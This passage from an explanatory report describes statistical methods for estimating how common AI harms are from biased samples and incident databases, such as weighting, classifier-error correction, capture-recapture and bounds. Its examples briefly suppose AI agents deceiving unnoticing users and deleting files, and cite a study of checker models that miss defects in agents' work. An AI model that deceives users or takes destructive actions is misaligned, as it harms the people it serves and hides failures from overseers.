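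Reweighting works better for evaluation data than for incident trackers, provided the evaluator knows how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use and the test prompts resemble the real ones. Reweighting an incident tracker would require knowing each country's or each harm's true share of all incidents, which nobody knows.

### Weighting each case by its chance of inclusion

Analysts can also weight individual cases. If a post had a 1% chance of entering the sample, it represents about 100 posts, so it receives a weight of 100. With π as the inclusion probability:

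estimated number of harmful posts = sum of 1 ÷ π over the harmful posts in the sample

This allows a team to concentrate on suspicious posts without exaggerating how common they are. In the following invented example, a program has sorted a platform's 100,000 posts by risk:

| Group | Posts | Chance of selection | Posts reviewed | Harmful posts found | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 300 | 600 |
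| Other | 98,000 | 1% | 980 | 5 | 500 |

Without weights, 305 of 1,980 posts are harmful, or 15%. With weights, the estimate is 1,100 of 100,000, or 1.1%. The weighted estimate is not very precise, because five posts account for nearly half of the 1,100, and finding one more like them would add 100.

Pinterest uses a version of this method every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. An item's chance of selection is proportional to:

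views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives an item some chance of selection even if its risk score is close to zero. An item that has no score yet receives the day's median score, so new material is not left out. The score affects only the chance of selection, and a language model then judges the item against Pinterest's written policy. Across policies, the resulting prevalence estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting those reports would have been a poor substitute. Pinterest keeps the prevalence levels confidential, so outsiders can copy the method but cannot learn how much prohibited content the site carries.

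Inverse probability weighting fails when a post's inclusion probability is zero. A hashtag search can never return a clip whose caption has no hashtag, so the clip's weight would be 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Raising the weights of the tagged posts does not help, because they may be quite unlike the untagged ones.

Many incidents have some chance of entering a news-based tracker, but nobody knows how large that chance is, so an estimate of the total depends almost entirely on the analyst's guess. Suppose a tracker holds seven faked videos of town councillors. If the analyst guesses that each video had a 0.7% chance of being included, the estimated total is 1,000 videos. A guess of 0.35% would give 2,000, and a guess of 1.4% would give 500.

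### Correcting for classifier errors

A classifier's mistakes change the measured prevalence in a predictable way. Let r be its recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. If the true prevalence is p, then:

share flagged = r × p + f × (1 − p)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same relationship for language models that grade other models' answers. Solving it for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

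true prevalence = (share flagged − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of posts, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The corrected prevalence is (2% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or about 1.3%. If the false-positive rate were 1.5%, the corrected prevalence would be about 0.6%, and at 2% it would be zero. As with the Observatory's scorer, small errors in the estimated false-positive rate can greatly change the result when genuine cases are rare. Dobi and colleagues treat a false-positive rate of at least a tenth of the measured prevalence as one reason to apply the correction.

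The correction can be large or trivial. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined security flaws in "skills", which are add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of them, and the corrected figure was 26.5%, because missed flaws and false positives nearly cancelled out. The corrected figure is still uncertain, because the false-positive rate came from eight mistakes on 137 harmless skills and could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11%. Over that range, the corrected prevalence falls from about 29% to 21%.

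In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the correction cut the share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%. The results also depended on which labels were treated as correct. The corrected share of educational posts was 19.5% using the agreed labels, 12.7% using only one annotator's labels, and 24.0% using only the other's.

For the Canadian election study by Livernoche and colleagues, the formula gives a deepfake share of about 9% on X and 1.8% on Bluesky. If the detector makes mistakes equally often on both platforms, the ratio of X's share to Bluesky's rises from 3.6 to about five.

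Error rates must be measured on a random sample of the same stream of posts. A classifier that rarely misjudges holiday photographs may often misjudge campaign graphics, so a test on the wrong material gives the wrong f. For this reason, Pinterest draws its checking samples by the same method as its main sample. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 checked cases per group were too few for a precise corrected result. It adds that a larger set would narrow the interval but would not show that error rates measured on one set of cases apply to another. The Loss of Control Observatory has this problem because its researchers tested their scorer on 52 posts that they chose deliberately.

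Weak classifiers cause trouble even when their error rates are known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula becomes unstable when r − f is small. With a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the difference is 0.1, so an error of one point in the share flagged becomes an error of ten points in the answer. The paper also considers a method that does not require r and f separately. In its simplest form:

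estimate = human rate on checked posts + (classifier rate on all posts − classifier rate on checked posts)

If people find harm in 1.4% of a random sample of posts, and the classifier flags 2.2% of that sample but 2.0% of all posts, the estimate is 1.4% + (2.0% − 2.2%) = 1.2%.

No formula can recover cases from a classifier that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions, reports one set of conversations in which the checker raised no alarms although there were defects. When a checker flags one case in ten, the study estimates that the true share of defective cases could be between 29% and 56%, but it presents this range only as a rough illustration.

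The correction works well for evaluation data, where the team can check a random sample of the results. In a hashtag sample, it can fix the labels but cannot add posts that the search missed. The OECD could use it to estimate what share of AI-related news events are incidents, if people checked a random sample of both accepted and rejected events. That would improve the monitor's count but would not show how many incidents never reached the news.

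### Estimating missed incidents from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. Analysts can treat two incident databases in the same way. If the lists hold n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m, then:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose a social media list has 698 incidents, a news-based list has 40, and 10 appear in both. The social media list contains a quarter of the incidents on the news list. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, the total is 698 × 40 ÷ 10 = 2,792. The two lists together hold 728 distinct incidents, so about 2,064 are missing from both.

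With an overlap of only ten incidents, the estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 1,700 to 4,900 from chance alone. Matching errors could also change the estimate, which would double to 5,584 if analysts recognised only five of the ten shared incidents and halve to 1,396 if they wrongly merged ten more pairs.

The formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that a case's presence on one list does not affect its chance of appearing on the other (*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, 2021). AI incidents often violate this assumption because journalists find stories in viral posts. Suppose six of the ten shared incidents reached the news only because a post about them went viral. Without those six, the news list would have 34 incidents, four of them shared, and the estimate would be 698 × 34 ÷ 4 = 5,933. The viral posts increased the overlap, which made the social media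 list look more complete than it was.

The lists can be dependent even if neither copies from the other. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, observe that lists of killings favour well-known victims and deaths in daylight, in cities and in front of witnesses. AI databases that favour widely publicised cases would be dependent in the same way.

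*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared US death certificates from 2015 with a list of police killings that the Guardian had compiled mainly from news reports. There were 599 deaths only on the Guardian's list, 36 only in the death certificates and 487 in both. The capture-recapture formula gives 1,086 × 523 ÷ 487 = 1,166 deaths, which suggests that both sources missed about 44. Assuming a strong dependence between the sources, based on lists of killings in Syria, raised the total only to 1,233. The effect was small because the Guardian's list contained 93% of the deaths in the death certificates, which left little room for hidden cases.

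Dependence mattered much more when the lists were less complete. An official study used two government databases to estimate that police committed 7,427 homicides in 2003–2009 and 2011. Ball and Lum, in *How many police homicides in the US?*, adjusted that estimate using the dependence they had seen between similar lists in Colombia and got about 10,000. The middle half of their adjusted estimates ran from 7,931 to 13,965. AI incident lists probably resemble this case more than the Guardian's, since a killing by police usually makes the local news and most AI harms do not.

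Feldman and colleagues also had to make the definitions agree. They removed 60 of the Guardian's 1,146 cases, such as pedestrians whom police cars had hit by accident, because death certificates would not record them as police killings. They could then match most of the others by name and year of birth. Databases define AI incidents differently and seldom have such identifiers for them. An analyst would also have to leave out the 5,312 hazards that Mengesha and colleagues counted in the OECD monitor.

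With three or more lists, analysts can estimate how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French health records, recommends at least three sources but found only one study that had used that many. A third AI database would help only if it had its own way of finding incidents. The MIT tracker takes its incidents from the AIID, so every incident in it would match one in the AIID, and the formula would return the AIID's total.

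Adding more lists would not reveal harms that none of them could record. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a model to estimate how many incidents every reporting system missed. Such a model can account for incidents that had some chance of being recorded. If AI agents also deceived 10,000 users who never noticed, the lists would still contain 698, 40 and 10 shared incidents, and the estimate would still be 2,792. The study also estimates deaths separately from incidents, which would be sensible for AI too, because one hidden incident may have one victim or thousands.

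This method counts incidents, so it cannot estimate the prevalence of harmful posts from a hashtag sample. Evaluators could use it if two teams searched the same model for flaws without sharing results, although both would tend to find the obvious flaws first.

### Calibrating public counts against developers' rates

If a developer knows how often a failure occurs in real use, researchers can work out what share of cases becomes public:

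share made public = public count ÷ (developer's rate × number of uses)

For example, a company might find five file deletions per 100,000 agent sessions in a random sample from a month with 40 million sessions, which implies 2,000 deletions. If a public tracker recorded 20 of them, 1% became public. If the tracker records 30 the next month, the estimate at the same 1% share is 30 ÷ 0.01 = 3,000 deletions. But if a well-known case had encouraged more users to post and raised the share to 1.5%, the actual number would still be 2,000. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the calibration regularly, and the company and the tracker would have to use the same definition of a deletion.

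The California test of driverless cars suggests how unstable this share can be. Abraham and colleagues report that companies filed up to 22 collisions a month between 2019 and early 2025, while the AIID never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in 54% of months. They also used each source separately to assign every month to a phase, such as "Rapid Expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. With monthly counts this small, some disagreement would occur even if the AIID recorded a constant share of collisions, and the AIID also includes a few crashes outside California. Still, multiplying the AIID's monthly count by a fixed number would not have given a useful estimate of collisions.

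California also requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive, which makes it possible to calculate incidents per mile. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AIID's count of incidents stayed flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing use, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the rate may not have changed.

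No such record exists for deepfakes, so the same team substituted the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that programmers had given to eight open-source projects on GitHub, and gave older stars gradually less weight. This measures interest in the eight tools, not the number of fakes people make with them, and it leaves out anyone who uses a commercial app.

Calibration is most promising for failures of named products, whether people report them on social media or in the press. It will rarely work for misuse, because a forger can choose among many tools and no developer sees how all of them are used.

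### Bounds under stated assumptions

When none of these corrections is possible, researchers can still publish a range and explain the assumption behind it. If a search covers a share c of all posts and finds a prevalence p among them, and the prevalence among the remaining posts lies between L and U, then:

lowest possible prevalence = c × p + (1 − c) × L

highest possible prevalence = c × p + (1 − c) × U

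Suppose the keywords in the deepfake audit reach 5% of a platform's posts, and 11% of those are deepfakes:

| Assumption about the other 95% of posts | Prevalence on the platform |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% to 96% |
| Deepfakes are no more common than among keyword posts | 0.6% to 11% |
| At most 1% are deepfakes | 0.6% to 1.5% |

The data are the same in every row, so the narrower ranges come entirely from the assumptions. Readers who reject an assumption can see what the estimate would be without it. These bounds account only for uncertainty from missing posts, and errors in sampling or classification would widen them. Unlike the keyword bootstrap, they allow for posts that contain none of the listed words.

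Bounds also show which comparisons would hold under a plausible amount of error. *Validating the Comparison* reports three measured differences between language-model results, of about 2, 7 and −17 percentage points, and considers the effect of an error of up to five points in every rate. Each difference could then be wrong by up to ten points, so only the −17-point difference would be certain to keep its sign. This test is useful for evaluation data because people usually want to know which of two models fails more often.

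Analysts who combine lists can vary the assumed dependence in the same way. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) did this with two lists of casualties. A small positive dependence barely changed the estimated total, but a stronger one raised it considerably. For a single incident tracker, the number of verified, distinct incidents is a sound lower bound on the total, but an upper bound requires outside evidence, which few trackers have.

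### Lessons from drug safety and aviation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects but does not learn about every case. Its *Drug Adverse Event Overview* explains that publicity and how long a drug has been on the market can affect whether people report a problem. A report also does not prove that the drug caused the problem. The FDA therefore warns against using the reports to estimate how often side effects occur, even though it has collected them for decades and doctors know far more about their patients than AI incident databases record about the people in news stories.

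Drug-safety analysts work around the missing denominator by comparing reports with one another. Suppose deleted files feature in 60 of 200 reports about one AI agent (30%) and 90 of 900 reports about other agents (10%). The higher share is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the agent deletes files more often per session. People may use it mainly for organising files, or one viral story may have prompted similar reports.

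A law passed in 2016 also requires the FDA to publish the criteria it uses to decide when to announce a possible new risk. AI trackers could do the same by stating in advance what kind of cluster would lead them to issue a warning. That would make it harder to pick out an alarming number after seeing the data. On 11 March 2026, the FDA moved its drug reports to a new Adverse Event Monitoring System, which also displays vaccine reports. The agency planned to add reports on medical devices and food in May. A shared system makes reports easier to search and compare, but it doesn't record how many patients took a drug without harm.

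Aviation has excellent records of flights and fatal accidents, but much weaker data on minor incidents. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses as a possible model for AI. Confidentiality can encourage people to admit mistakes, but reporting is still incomplete because some people do not know the system exists and others think an incident is too minor to report. The FAA recommends using the reports to identify hazards, but advises against using them to determine trends.

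*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines official accident records from several countries, summarises research on why reporting varies. In American commercial aviation, voluntary reports tended to increase after accidents. Pilots in Greece said they feared blame and damage to their careers. Between 1996 and 2017, news coverage per fatal accident increased while fatal accidents became rarer, so a database built from news could have shown a rise even as flying became safer. Formal investigations are also an incomplete source, since only 57% of 269 commercial accidents in 2018–2023 had a published final report.

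AI companies could adopt confidential reporting for their staff and customers, especially for failures that would never produce a screenshot.

### Matching corrections to samples

| Correction | Hashtag and keyword samples | News-based trackers | Evaluation and usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Rarely available to outsiders | Only for checking existing entries | Yes, with access to the full logs |
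| Reweighting groups | Only for posts the keywords can reach | No, because the true mix is unknown | Yes, if the mix of real prompts is known |
| Weighting by inclusion probability | No, because untagged posts have no chance of entering | No, because the probabilities are unknown | Yes, if the team sets the probabilities |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | Yes, for labels within the sample | Yes, for the share of news events that are incidents | Yes, with a random checking sample |
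| Overlap between lists | For incidents only, and usually too low | Usually too low, because lists share sources | For flaws that separate teams find |
| Calibration against developers' rates | For failures of named products | For failures of named products | Supplies the rate |
| Bounds | Yes, but often very wide | A lower bound, rarely an upper one | Yes, especially for comparing models |

Most of these corrections are impossible for outsiders unless a database explains how it collected its cases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared AIAAIC with the AIID and found that they store different details in different structures, which makes it harder to match their incidents. A database that wants others to use its numbers should publish at least the following:

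- **Query:** every search term and filter, with the date of each change.
- **Dates:** when each event happened, when someone first reported it and when the database collected the report.
- **Platform:** the sites or news sources searched, the software used and whether the results were ranked.
- **Unit:** whether one entry means a post, an event or a whole campaign, and the rules for merging reports.
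- **Error rates:** precision, recall and the false-positive rate, with the size of the checking sample and how the team chose it.
- **Exclusions:** the languages, users and types of content left out, and the number of cases rejected at each stage.
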